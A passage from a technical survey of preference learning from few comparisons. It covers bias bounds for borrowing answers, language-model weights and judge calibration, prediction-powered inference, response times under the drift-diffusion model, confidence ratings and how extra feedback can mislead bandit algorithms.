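Borrowing comparisons from another pair requires the two pairs to have similar preference probabilities, but the candidates themselves can differ. In the 16-item matrix, squid beats mackerel 61% of the time, almost the same rate at which fatty tuna beats salmon. In a linear feature model, two pairs have the same preference probability whenever their feature differences are the same. If price is the only feature that matters, a £5 saving between two cheap meals has the same effect as a £5 saving between two expensive ones. A designer who trusts such a model should therefore compare x_A − x_B with x_C − x_D. A graph that links only similar candidates will miss many useful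 pairs.

The graph can still provide a bias bound under a Lipschitz condition. If scores differ by at most L for each unit of distance and the link is logistic, p(A,B) and p(C,D) differ by at most

V = (L/4) · (distance from A to C + distance from B to D).

A similarity cut-off that looks strict may still allow too much bias for borrowing to help. In the running example, borrowing narrows the interval only if V is below 0.31. At a cut-off of 0.85, each distance can be as large as 0.15, so V is 0.075·L. If L is 1, V is 0.075, which is low enough. But fatty tuna beats plain tuna 68% of the time, which is a score difference of 0.77. If these two are 0.15 apart, L must be at least 5.1, so V is at least 0.38, which is too high.

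### Asking a language model about four items

Wang and colleagues use the graph to choose which pairs to consider, then ask a language model for the weights. They give GPT-3.5-Turbo descriptions of four items and tell it to assume that the user strongly prefers A to B. The model has to reason briefly about how this affects the chance that the user prefers C to D, then give a number from 0 to 1. In one example, A and C are shrimp, B is sea eel and D is salmon roe, and the answer is 0.8. In an example with cars, the model gives 0.75 because C has the same body type and transmission as A.

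The sushi prompt wrongly describes shrimp as a blue-skinned fish and salmon roe as squid or octopus. The model's explanation doesn't mention either error, so a plausible explanation is no evidence that the input was right. The temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, was 0.9, so the same question could produce a different weight next time.

A more basic problem is that the model's answer, c, is a conditional probability, while the coverage theorem requires the ratio w = q/p, where p and q are the shares of people who prefer A to B and C to D, respectively. The ratio equals c only if c′, the probability that someone who prefers B to A also prefers C to D, is zero, and the prompt has no question about c′.

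This can give a high weight to evidence unrelated to A and B, even when the language model answers correctly. People prefer mildly fatty tuna to squilla, a kind of mantis shrimp, 87% of the time. If C and D are these two and the choice between A and B is unrelated, the correct answer to the four-item question is 0.87. With enough borrowed answers, the augmented estimate for A over B approaches 0.87/0.87 = 1, whatever people think of A and B.

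Asking both questions would reveal this, because c and c′ would be equal. The version of the augmented bound that measures outcomes from even odds can use the difference between them as a weight, since q = c·p + c′·(1 − p) and therefore

q − 1/2 = (c − c′)·(p − 1/2) + (c + c′ − 1)/2.

When c and c′ add up to 1, the last term is zero and the correct weight is c − c′. An answer of 0.8 to the first question and 0.2 to the second therefore gives a weight of 0.6, not 0.8. In the running example, this changes the centred estimate from 0.69 ± 0.32 to 0.73 ± 0.38. When c and c′ don't add up to 1, the last term is a bias that the interval must allow for.

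These formulas describe a population in which each person has one firm preference about each pair. For a single person, the theorem assumes fixed probabilities and independent answers, so an answer about A and B changes our belief about what kind of person is answering, but not how often that person chooses C over D. A language model's estimate is therefore better suited to setting a prior, a starting distribution that later answers can correct.

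*Agentic-Priors* (2026) compares two ways of using a model like this. One takes the prior from a language model and updates it with the user's choices by Bayes' rule. The other puts those choices in the prompt and has the model predict the next one. Updating the prior was never significantly worse than prompting, and on four datasets prompting fell further behind as choices came in, by up to 17 percentage points. The prior's accuracy advantage over starting with no information disappeared after a single choice on three datasets, but an advantage of two to four points remained at the end on three others. Models with a prior learned from other people's choices did better than either method.

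### How well calibrated the numbers are

A stated probability is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of how good stated probabilities are, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026) asked 15 frontier models how confident they were in their answers. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A calibrated random guesser would score 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The model with the most accurate answers was not the best calibrated, so a designer can't choose an annotator by accuracy alone.

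Those were the models' judgements of their own answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has evidence closer to the present task. A language model stated the probability that A was better than B for 490 pairs, with these results:

| Range of stated probabilities | Average stated probability | How often A won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
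| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The average error is 0.12, compared with 0.27 for probabilities computed from the model's own token probabilities. The fourth row is the most worrying for setting weights, because A won less often there than in the third row. If that difference is more than chance, no rescaling that keeps the numbers in order can correct it.

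An error of 0.12 in the weight matters in the running example. The augmented estimate for A over B is 0.77 with a weight of 0.8, but it would be 0.85 if the correct weight were 0.68 and 0.70 if it were 0.92.

A conditional question adds another source of error. In *BayesBench* (2026), smaller models updated too little on the evidence, while larger models could move too far towards the extremes when the evidence was lopsided. Switching models could therefore shift all the weights in one direction.

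Human comparisons can correct some of this. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses them to convert the gap between a judge's scores for two answers into a probability. These probabilities are approximately calibrated for most of the judges and datasets tested, and in the worst case the judge is overconfident by about ten percentage points. But a correction learned on one kind of question may not work on another, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested this.

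Another check is reversing the order of the options. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages a judge's probabilities over both orders and discards judgements that remain too uncertain. With a target error rate of 10%, the judgements it kept were wrong 9.7% to 9.9% of the time. Its error guarantee requires new comparisons to resemble those used to set the uncertainty threshold, and they may not when a bandit algorithm chooses the questions.

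Good calibration is also not enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An annotator that gives 0.8 to every set of four items could likewise be right on average but useless for choosing which pairs to borrow from.

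### Correcting model labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses many cheap model labels and subtracts their average error, which it measures on a small human sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the simplest version:

estimate = average model label − average of (model label − human label).

The first average is over cases with only a model label, and the second is over cases with both. If both sets of cases are random samples from the same population, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly biased.

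Suppose we want to estimate how often one chatbot beats another across many prompts, and the true rate is 60%. We have 100 human labels and 2,000 further prompts with only a model label. The model agrees with people equally often whichever chatbot they prefer. The table shows how many human labels alone would give the same precision as the combined estimate. The last column is for a tuned version of that estimate, which multiplies every model label by the constant that minimises the variance.

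| Agreement with people | Win rate from model labels alone | Equivalent human labels, simple version | Equivalent human labels, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.54 | 78 | 117 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 114 | 150 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 215 | 250 |

When the model agrees with people 70% of the time, the simple version does worse than ignoring the model. It starts to help at about 77% agreement. The tuned version helps in all three cases, but even at 80% agreement, 2,000 model labels are worth only about 50 human answers. In practice, the designer has to estimate the constant from the same small human sample.

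The method doesn't help estimate one person's preference between A and B, because the model gives the same label each time and the label cancels. If the model always labels A the winner and A wins 60% of the direct comparisons, the estimate is 1 − (1 − 0.6) = 0.6, which is the direct win rate. The model's labels help only when they vary from case to case and the target is an average over those cases, such as a win rate across prompts or opponents.

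A further correction is needed when the system chooses pairs based on earlier answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides each human answer's contribution by the probability with which the system chose that pair. An answer about a pair with a 1% chance of selection counts 50 times as much as one about a pair with a 50% chance, which makes up for how rarely the first pair appears. The paper's method, PP-Rank, also tunes the influence of the model labels.

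A test of PP-Rank ranked ten language models using 10,000 human comparisons and 30,000 prompts that had only labels from a model judge. A reward model, which scores answers, stood in for the humans, so the results don't show how well the judge would match real people. Compared with using human labels alone, PP-Rank reduced the average interval width from 0.341 to 0.276, about the same reduction as collecting 50% more human labels.

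When the system concentrated on the leading models, the lowest coverage of nominal 90% intervals for the score differences was 88% with PP-Rank. It was 40% for human labels without the correction for selection, and zero for both model labels alone and PPI++, an earlier prediction-powered method that lacks this correction. PPI++ reached 86% when the system chose pairs almost evenly, so most of its low coverage came from how the system chose pairs.

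PP-Rank needs every pair to keep some minimum chance of selection. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if a pair's chance falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, even with a fixed model judge. This requirement conflicts with RUCB, which stops asking about poor candidates to limit regret. It is also impractical with 100 candidates and 200 questions. If one question in ten is chosen at random, a given pair has about a 0.002% chance of being chosen that way in each round. An answer about a pair that can only be chosen at random would then count almost 50,000 times.

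*DIAL* (2026) saves more human comparisons by making a stronger assumption, that the human scores are combinations of a few patterns in the language models' scores. With N candidates, n human comparisons and d patterns, the expected excess error falls from about (N − 1)/(2n) to d/(2n) when n is large. For 100 candidates and one pattern, the error is 99 times smaller. This saving depends on the human scores fitting those patterns, so *DIAL* carries the same risk as a feature model.

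Prediction-powered inference does not provide V either, because it corrects an average error and V has to hold for each pair that borrows. The average error can be zero even if the error is +0.2 on half the pairs and −0.2 on the rest.

### The cost of checking similarity

The remaining option is to compare enough times to see whether C and D really behave like A and B. A standard test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time needs about 350 answers on each pair, or about 700 in total, to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7. In the running example, the 20 answers about C and D are worth about 12 direct answers under the augmented bound and about ten under MIN-UCB's rule with V = 0.1. Even if the two pairs were identical, those 20 answers would be worth at most 20 direct ones.

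The test would also make borrowing unnecessary, because with 350 direct answers about A and B, and everything else unchanged, the half-width from direct counts alone is about 0.08.

Showing that two rates are close is harder than showing that they differ. A test may find no difference only because it has too few answers. If A wins six of ten comparisons and C wins 14 of 20, the observed rates differ by 0.1, but the textbook 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.26 to 0.46. Showing that the rates are within 0.1 of each other, with the same power and error rate, takes about 410 answers per pair if both true rates are exactly 0.6, and more than 1,100 if they are 0.6 and 0.65. Cheung and Lyu's impossibility result has a similar basis, since justifying trust in borrowed data requires the same answers that borrowing was supposed to make unnecessary.

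A company with many users can spread the work of estimating similarity across them. Suppose it picks 80 random links between pairs, such as the link between the pair (A, B) and the pair (C, D), and collects 20 answers for each of the two pairs in a link, 3,200 in all. For each link, it squares the difference between the two win rates and subtracts about 0.02, the amount expected from chance. If the true differences are all 0.1, the results will average about 0.01, with a standard error of 0.005. The company can use this average for later users, as long as their tastes resemble those of the people sampled.

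But the result is still an average. Even if we knew the average squared difference was exactly 0.01, up to 11% of the links could differ by 0.3 or more, and at V = 0.3 borrowing barely narrows the interval in the running example. A limit of 0.1 for every pair therefore has to come from knowing why the pairs should behave alike, for example because two implant settings produce nearly the same electric field.

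## Using response times, ratings and other signals from the person

Checking whether two pairs are really alike uses up answers that borrowing was meant to save. Another way to learn more from a limited number of questions is to collect a second signal with each choice, such as how long the person took or how sure they felt. A single choice shows which candidate the person picked but very little about how strong the preference is, and a second signal can provide that information. Most of these signals require some effort from the person, but the system can record response time without asking anything.

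### How choices and times are related

The drift-diffusion model, from psychology, treats a choice as the result of evidence that builds up over time. The evidence starts at zero and moves towards A or B at an average rate v, the drift, plus random noise. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. A stronger preference means a larger drift, and a more cautious person has a higher barrier. The response time is the time the evidence takes to reach a barrier (the decision time) plus the time needed to read the question and press a button (the non-decision time).

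Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version of the model with these formulas:

- chance of choosing A: 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))
- mean choice, with A coded as +1 and B as −1: tanh(av)
- mean decision time: (a/v) · tanh(av), or a² if v is 0

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2av, so all of that model's assumptions about choices still apply. The third adds an assumption about times. Dividing the second by the third gives

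mean choice / mean decision time = v/a.

Suppose a is 1, and two pairs have drifts of 3 and 4. The favourites win 99.75% and 99.97% of the time. With 40 answers on each pair, there is about a 90% chance that both favourites win every time, and in that case we can't tell from the choices which preference is stronger. But the mean decision time is 0.33 seconds for the first pair and 0.25 seconds for the second, and with the same 40 answers per pair this difference is about 2.3 times its standard error.

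The ratio is also an efficient estimate. Under the model, the likelihood of a choice c made in time t depends on the drift v only through exp(a·c·v − v²·t/2). The maximum-likelihood estimate of v from several answers about one pair is therefore a·Σc/Σt, or a times the observed ratio of choices to times. Its standard error is about 1/√Σt. The table compares this estimate with one from choices alone, again with a = 1.

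| Drift | Win rate | Mean decision time (seconds) | Choices without times that match one choice with its time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 34 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

In the first row, which is the running example, A beats B 60% of the time. Ten answers with response times then give about as much information as 10.3 answers without them, so recording times barely narrows the interval. The gain is largest for pairs with an obvious winner, but a system that treats every pair separately doesn't need it there.

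Response times are therefore most useful when pairs share something, such as feature weights. Suppose the candidates differ in one feature, and a gap of x units gives a drift of x. With choices alone, the most informative pairs are about 1.2 units apart, where the person chooses the preferred candidate 92% of the time. Pairs further apart provide less information about the weight because the choice is nearly certain. With response times as well, the information keeps growing with the gap, so easy questions can help to answer hard ones.

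### The estimator and its tests

Li, Zhang and colleagues turn this into a method for candidates with features. For each pair the system has asked about, it divides the sum of the choices by the sum of the decision times. It then fits these ratios to the feature differences by least squares, weighting each pair by its number of answers. The result estimates θ/a, where θ is the list of feature weights and a is the barrier. The barrier can stay unknown because dividing all the weights by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

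An algorithm that uses the estimate divides a fixed amount of time into phases and drops the candidates with the lowest estimated scores after each phase. The time limit is in seconds rather than questions, so questions that people answer quickly use up less of it.

The tests used three datasets of real choices and response times:

- 42 people chose between gambles over two foods, with 60 to 200 questions each.
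- 31 people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a fixed reference snack, ten times per snack.
- 39 people chose between two snacks, with 49 to 100 questions each.

Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person and used it to simulate new answers, with 300 runs per person and setting. Adding response times lowered the chance of naming the wrong candidate in all three datasets. In a separate test with ten artificial candidates and 50 questions, response times helped most when preferences were strong and did no harm when they were weak.

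The people were real, but the answers in the tests came from the same model that the estimator assumes. The results show how much response times help if that model is right, but a real person's response times may not help as much.

Non-decision time is one reason for doubt. It averaged between 0.37 and 0.75 seconds in the three datasets, while the mean decision times for drifts of 3 and 4 differ by only 0.08 seconds. If the system doesn't subtract a non-decision time of 0.5 seconds, the ratio for a drift of 3 is twice the ratio for a drift of 1, when it should be three times as large. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that using total response times made little difference to finding the best candidate, which is plausible because the distortion preserves the order of the drifts for a single person. The distortion is still a problem for anyone who needs the size of a preference or an interval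 around it.

The estimator also needs several answers per pair. With one answer, the ratio is c/t, and a few very short times push its average up. At a = 1 it averages 0.37 when the true drift is 0.20, and about 4 when the true drift is 3. A system with 100 candidates and 200 questions will ask about most pairs once at most. It can avoid dividing by single times by using the likelihood directly, which gives

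θ/a = (Σ t·x·xᵀ)⁻¹ · Σ c·x,

where the sums run over individual answers and x is the feature difference in each. The matrix is like V in the feature models above, except that each comparison counts in proportion to its decision time and there is no starting value.

### Errors in the time model

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with a setting where the system does not choose the questions and the score may come from a neural network. Write r for the score difference, which is the drift, and set a = 1. An obvious approach is to train one model to predict the mean decision time m for each pair, then choose r to minimise the average of

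(c − r·m)².

An error in m directly causes an error in r. For example, if the true drift is 3 and the predicted time is 10% too long, the estimate is 2.73.

Their orthogonal loss corrects for this with a rough first estimate r₀, which can come from choices alone:

(c − (t − m)·r₀ − r·m)².

If the predicted time is too long, t − m is negative on average, and the middle term makes up for most of the error. For a single pair, the remaining error in r is

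(r − r₀) · (true mean time / m − 1),

where r here is the true value. The two errors multiply, so both have to be large to do much damage. With the same 10% error in m and a first estimate of 2.4, the result is 2.95 instead of 2.73.

The correction works for errors in predicting the times but not for errors in recording them. If the system underestimates the non-decision time by 0.1 seconds, every decision time is 0.1 seconds too long, and so is m if the system learned it from those times. The two errors cancel in t − m but not in r·m, so the estimate for a drift of 3 falls to 2.3. Sawarni and colleagues state that a wrong non-decision time has only a second-order effect, but the effect in this calculation is first-order.

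One experiment used preferences generated from random neural networks and trained on 2,000 pairs, with the barrier unknown. The table shows the error in the estimated scores and the regret from picking the candidate with the higher estimate, at the lowest and highest barriers tested.

| Barrier | Measure | Choices only | Obvious loss with times | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mean squared error | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
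| 0.5 | Regret | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 2.5 | Mean squared error | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| 2.5 | Regret | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

Using response times reduced regret by about 15% to 18%. The orthogonal loss contributed little of that reduction and mainly improved the estimated size of the preferences. It also did better in a test on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, but a model produced both the choices and the response times in that test too.

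The likelihood leads to a simpler loss, r²·t/2 − c·r, which also works with a neural network and needs no predicted times. The experiments compare the orthogonal loss only with the obvious loss and with learning from choices alone, so they don't show whether the extra models are worth fitting when the drift-diffusion model holds.

### Using only the order of the times

People differ in speed for reasons unrelated to preference. In the food-gamble data, the fitted barriers ranged from 0.72 for the least cautious person to 2.47 for the most cautious. On an even choice, the model's mean decision times for these two people are 0.5 and 6.1 seconds. Pooling response times without correcting for this difference would make a quick person appear to have strong preferences.

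*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. It assumes that faster answers within a group tend to mean stronger preferences, but uses no formula relating speed to strength. The method has three steps.

1. Sort the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, and add an imaginary comparison with a score difference of zero at the end.
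2. Compute each comparison's score difference, which is the chosen candidate's score minus the other's.
3. Fit the scores so that the sorted order is as probable as possible. The probability that a comparison comes next is exp(its score difference), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the comparisons not yet placed.

Suppose one answer took 1.2 seconds and another took 2.3, and their current score differences are 1.7 and 0.5. The observed order then has probability 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42. If the faster answer had the smaller difference, the probability would be 0.17, so training would change the scores. The imaginary comparison keeps the chosen candidate's score above the other's. When a group contains only one comparison, the method is the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry model, so answers without a usable time can stay in the data.

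With simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as a Bradley–Terry model to reach the same performance. The simulation gave each group its own speed, and a method that predicted times from a fixed formula did worse than one that ignored them. Shuffling the times made ResponseRank notably worse, which shows that its gain depended on the information in them.

Real response times, by contrast, performed poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model outputs, with four judgements per comparison. Sorting the answers by worker and text length did not solve the problem. One possible reason is that the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities and write a justification, so the recorded time covered much more than the choice. Reading time could also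 hide the effect. A designer who wants to use response times should therefore record the time of the choice before asking for anything else.

Other strength signals in the same dataset did better. Ranking comparisons by agreement among the four workers raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched the final Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer comparisons. Ranking by whether a worker called the preference slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

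Agreement requires no new answers if the judgements already exist, but otherwise it takes four answers per comparison. It measures how widely people share a preference, not how strongly they hold it, so four people who all slightly prefer the same answer agree completely. A system that learns one person's taste can't use agreement.

### Stated confidence

A system can ask how sure the person is. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* while tuning the vibration of a game controller. Each of 13 people compared 40 pairs of vibrations and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. The system modelled the scores with a Gaussian process over four settings, such as intensity and rhythm, and chose pairs to maximise the expected information from the answer.

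The rating sets the amount of noise in the likelihood. If the score difference is Δ, the chance of choosing the first vibration is

Φ(Δ / √(2λ² + σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, λ is a small fixed noise level, and σ depends on the rating. The values below ignore λ.

| Confidence | σ | Chance of choosing the better vibration if Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% |
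| 3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.01 | almost 100% |

An answer rated 1 therefore has almost no effect on the estimate, while one rated 5 almost settles which vibration is better. This makes the estimate sensitive to highly rated mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, unless λ is large enough to allow for them.

The formula also misses some of the information the rating carries about the strength of a preference. People are often unsure because the two options are nearly equal, so a low rating is evidence that Δ is close to zero, but the system only discounts the answer. A rating of 5 is compatible with a tiny difference, because with σ at 0.01, even Δ = 0.05 makes the choice almost certain. A model that predicted the rating from Δ, as the drift-diffusion model predicts time, could use both kinds of evidence, but it would also need an assumption about how each person uses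 the scale.

The fitted model predicted 92.3% of the choices in a short test after the 40 comparisons. Each person answered four test questions, 52 in all, and most were easy. The first compared the predicted best vibration with the predicted worst, the second compared the best with a middling one, the third repeated the second in reverse order, and the fourth used two very different vibrations with clearly different predicted scores. When people set the controls themselves, their favourite vibration ranked on average at the 81st percentile of the model's predictions.

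These results suggest that the whole system works, but no participant used a version without confidence ratings, so we can't tell what the ratings added. Participants reported a low workload, 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 20. The 40 rounds took 12 minutes and 43 seconds on average, or 19 seconds each, including repeated playback. If a rating takes four of those 19 seconds, leaving it out would allow about 50 comparisons in the same time. The ratings would then have to be at least as useful as ten more comparisons to justify the time they take.

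### Labels for single candidates

A person can label candidates one at a time as bad, acceptable or good, instead of comparing two. POLAR, a toolbox for tuning robots to their users' preferences, learns from both these ordinal labels and comparisons.

The usual model adds noise to the candidate's score and places cut-offs between the labels. If the noise is logistic and the cut-offs are at −1 and 1, a candidate with a score of 0.5 is labelled "bad" 18% of the time, "acceptable" 44% and "good" 38%. The system fits the scores and cut-offs together, so labels for A and for B both add evidence about p(A,B).

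Labelling candidates separately is an inefficient way to compare a single pair. With the cut-offs above and both scores near zero, one label for A and one for B give as much information about their difference as 0.57 of a direct comparison. But the same two labels also give information about every other pair that includes A or B. With 100 candidates, 200 questions provide two labels for each, which is equivalent to about 1.1 direct comparisons for each of the 4,950 pairs. This assumes that each candidate has a single score, however, and under that assumption a Bradley–Terry model can do about as well with 200 comparisons spread evenly over the candidates.

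Using labels also means assuming that the cut-offs stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people lack a stable scale for ratings. A vibration rated 5 early in a session might get a 3 later, after stronger ones. If the cut-offs rise by 0.5 between the labels for two equally good candidates, the later one looks worse, and the estimated chance that the earlier one wins rises from 50% to 62%. Collecting more labels in the same order would repeat the error. Mixing the order of the candidates and repeating a few labels late in the session makes such a shift easier to see.

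### Ratings that rule candidates out

In *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combine ratings and comparisons without putting them on one scale. In each round, the system gets a rating for one candidate and a comparison between two. The method assumes only that, of two candidates, the one with the higher average rating wins more than half of their comparisons.

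Because this assumption is weak, a rating difference of 0.1 doesn't determine whether p(A,B) is 0.55 or 0.95. Ratings therefore can't narrow the interval around p(A,B) and can only help to rule candidates out.

ElimFusion, the simpler of the two algorithms, keeps one list of candidates that might still be the best. It removes a candidate if the upper end of the confidence interval for its rating is below the lower end for the top-rated candidate. It also removes a candidate if the upper end of the interval for its win rate against another candidate on the list is below 1/2. The algorithm can therefore drop a candidate as soon as either kind of feedback is clear.

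The other algorithm, DecoFusion, works out which kind of feedback is cheaper for each candidate and explores that candidate mainly through it. Let Δ_R be a candidate's gap to the best in average rating, and Δ_D the best candidate's margin over it in comparisons. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much the regret from ratings counts, and 1 − α does the same for comparisons. Apart from constants, a worse candidate then adds

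min(α/Δ_R, (1 − α)/Δ_D) · log T

to the regret over T rounds. Wang, Zeng and colleagues prove that no algorithm with reliable long-run performance can do better, as long as the best candidate is also the most informative opponent for each of the others.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a candidate has a rating gap of 0.02 and loses to the best candidate 60% of the time. The table gives the factor in front of log T for this candidate, again without constants.

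| Method | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate algorithms for ratings and comparisons | 150 | 150 |
| ElimFusion | 60 | 150 |
| DecoFusion | 5 | 5 |

ElimFusion's bound for comparisons gets worse in proportion to the number of candidates, so it loses its advantage when there are many. A shared list is easy to build, but its guarantee offers little in this case, where side information is most needed.

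If one kind of feedback adds no regret, such as ratings from a panel the company already pays for, α is 0 and DecoFusion's total regret stops growing with T. The system can explore through the ratings and show the user only the candidate that looks best. This again requires the panel and the user to have the same favourite.

### Questions about features and written reasons

In a feature model, the system can ask about the features themselves. "Would you rather have a phone that is £50 cheaper or one that lasts three hours longer?" is a comparison between two imaginary candidates. The answer enters the likelihood like any other, and the feature difference goes into the matrix V. The question has to state amounts, because "Does price matter more than battery life?" has no definite feature difference, and the system would have to assume one to use the answer.

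These questions help most when the real candidates don't vary enough. Suppose that in all 20 comparisons so far, one candidate was a unit higher in both features, because expensive phones also have better batteries. The answers show how much the person values the two features together, but not how much they value each one. For a new pair that differs by one unit in feature 1 only, the uncertainty is 0.72, and another comparison like the first 20 leaves it at 0.72. One question that trades a unit of feature 1 against a unit of feature 2 lowers it to 0.42.

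A recommender system can ask about key terms in the same way, for example whether the person prefers jazz or folk. One way to use the answer is to average the features of the candidates each term applies to and treat the two averages as candidates. Such a question is short and can cover dozens of candidates at once. But someone who loves two jazz albums out of ten and dislikes the other eight may still say they like jazz, even though their average score for the ten is low. The model also has to assume that the same weights guide the person's answer about their general taste and their actual choices.

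Written reasons are harder to use. If a person picks A over B "because the text is bigger", a reader or a language model can turn the reason into an extra answer about text size alone. Suppose this is the first question, and A is one unit higher than B in both text size and contrast. After the choice, the uncertainty about a pair that differs only in text size, by one unit, is 0.82. Counting the reason as a separate answer lowers it to 0.63.

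That calculation is too optimistic, because the person gives the reason and the choice at the same moment. If they misread the question, both are wrong, and counting them as independent makes the interval too narrow. A reason should therefore get less weight than a new comparison. If a language model interprets the reason, its mistakes add to the error, as with the weights in the previous section.

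Reasons may be more useful for finding features that the model lacks. If several people mention the colour of a button and no feature records it, the model is missing something that affects their choices. Reading 20 reasons can reveal this gap before the system has asked hundreds of questions. Reasons used this way don't have to enter the likelihood, and the system can ask for one after only every tenth choice to save the person time.

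### Choosing a signal

A signal that makes each question take 25% longer has to add at least 25% more information, or the time is better spent on more comparisons.

| Signal | Cost to the person | When a system can use it | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | None | The person answers without interruption, and the system can time the choice alone | Times follow the drift-diffusion model, with a known non-decision time |
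| Order of times | None | Each person gives several answers under similar conditions | Within a group, faster means stronger |
| Confidence | A rating per choice | Almost always | A given rating means the same amount of noise for everyone, throughout the session |
| Ordinal label | A judgement per candidate | People can judge a candidate on its own | Each candidate has one score, and the cut-offs stay fixed |
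| Rating used to rule candidates out | A judgement per candidate | Ratings already exist or are cheap | Ratings and comparisons have the same winner |
| Feature or key-term question | A short but abstract question | The features mean something to the person | Stated trade-offs match actual choices |
| Written reason | The most time and effort | The person is willing to write, and someone can check the interpretation | The stated reason is what decided the choice |

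When a short interview has to cover 100 candidates and there are a few trusted features, questions about trade-offs between those features are the first thing to try, because one answer can reduce the uncertainty about many pairs. Without trusted features, another direct comparison is usually a safer use of the person's time than a rating.

Response times are worth recording, but a system should use them in its estimates only after checking whether quick answers reflect strong preferences. If they do, people should repeat their quick choices more consistently than their slow ones when shown the same pairs again. If quick choices are not repeated more consistently, the times probably reflect reading speed or distraction, and using them can make the estimates worse.

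## Recognising when extra feedback makes results worse

Response times that measure distraction are only one kind of harmful feedback, and the remedy depends on the cause. Collecting more answers can overcome random mistakes, but it makes a wrong assumption look more certain. A designer therefore needs to identify the cause before collecting more feedback.

### Locking in a wrong answer

Suppose A is the best candidate and truly beats B 55% of the time. A has won six of ten direct comparisons, about as expected. The system also has 1,000 borrowed answers from a pair that it wrongly treats as equivalent, and A's counterpart won only 42% of those. The pooled win rate is 426/1,010, or 0.42. With t = 1,010 and α = 0.51, the half-width is 0.06, so the upper end of the interval is 0.48.

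RUCB now removes A from the pool of possible winners, because A's upper bound against B is below 1/2. It won't choose A as B's opponent either, since B's bound against itself is 1/2, which is higher. So the system stops comparing A with B and doesn't collect the 235 or so additional direct answers that would bring A's upper bound back to 1/2. The half-width also grows slowly with t, but that growth alone wouldn't bring the bound back to 1/2 until about question 180,000. Until then, if B beats all the other candidates, the system shows B and loses 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds.

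This failure is hard to notice because the interval is narrow and the system has settled on a winner. Ten direct answers are too few to reveal the problem, since an 80% chance of distinguishing 55% from 42% takes about 130. A useful check is to compute each bound with and without the borrowed answers. Here the upper bound is 0.48 with them and above 1 without them, so the system has eliminated A based on the borrowed answers alone.

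A bias bound prevents the error if it is large enough. With V = 0.13, the true difference between the pairs, the pooled upper bound is 0.61. V = 0.02 would be just enough to keep A in the pool, although the interval would still exclude 0.55. A designer who can't supply V can use borrowed answers to decide what to ask first and eliminate candidates using only direct answers. Eliminating candidates this way takes many questions, so a short interview can do it only for a few finalists. Cheung and Lyu's impossibility result means that no method can avoid the need for many direct answers in general.

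Old answers from the same person can cause the same problem if the person's taste changes. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, simulated 50 users of a personal agent, a program that carries out requests with external tools. For each request, the agent chose one of six tools and learned whether it was the one the user wanted. In one test, every user's preferences changed halfway through 500 rounds. An agent that always picked the tool with the highest success rate so far reached 18% accuracy on new requests, compared with 34% when preferences stayed fixed. An agent that used upper confidence bounds fell only from 38% to 35%. This second agent also used the wording of the request, so exploration may not explain the whole difference. Confidence bounds helped because new failures kept lowering the estimate for the previously favoured tool, whereas in the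 example with A and B, the system collects no new answers about the pair.

### Overestimating how reliable a person is

The imperfect-rater model described earlier multiplies each score difference by a factor β, which measures how consistently the rater picks the better option.

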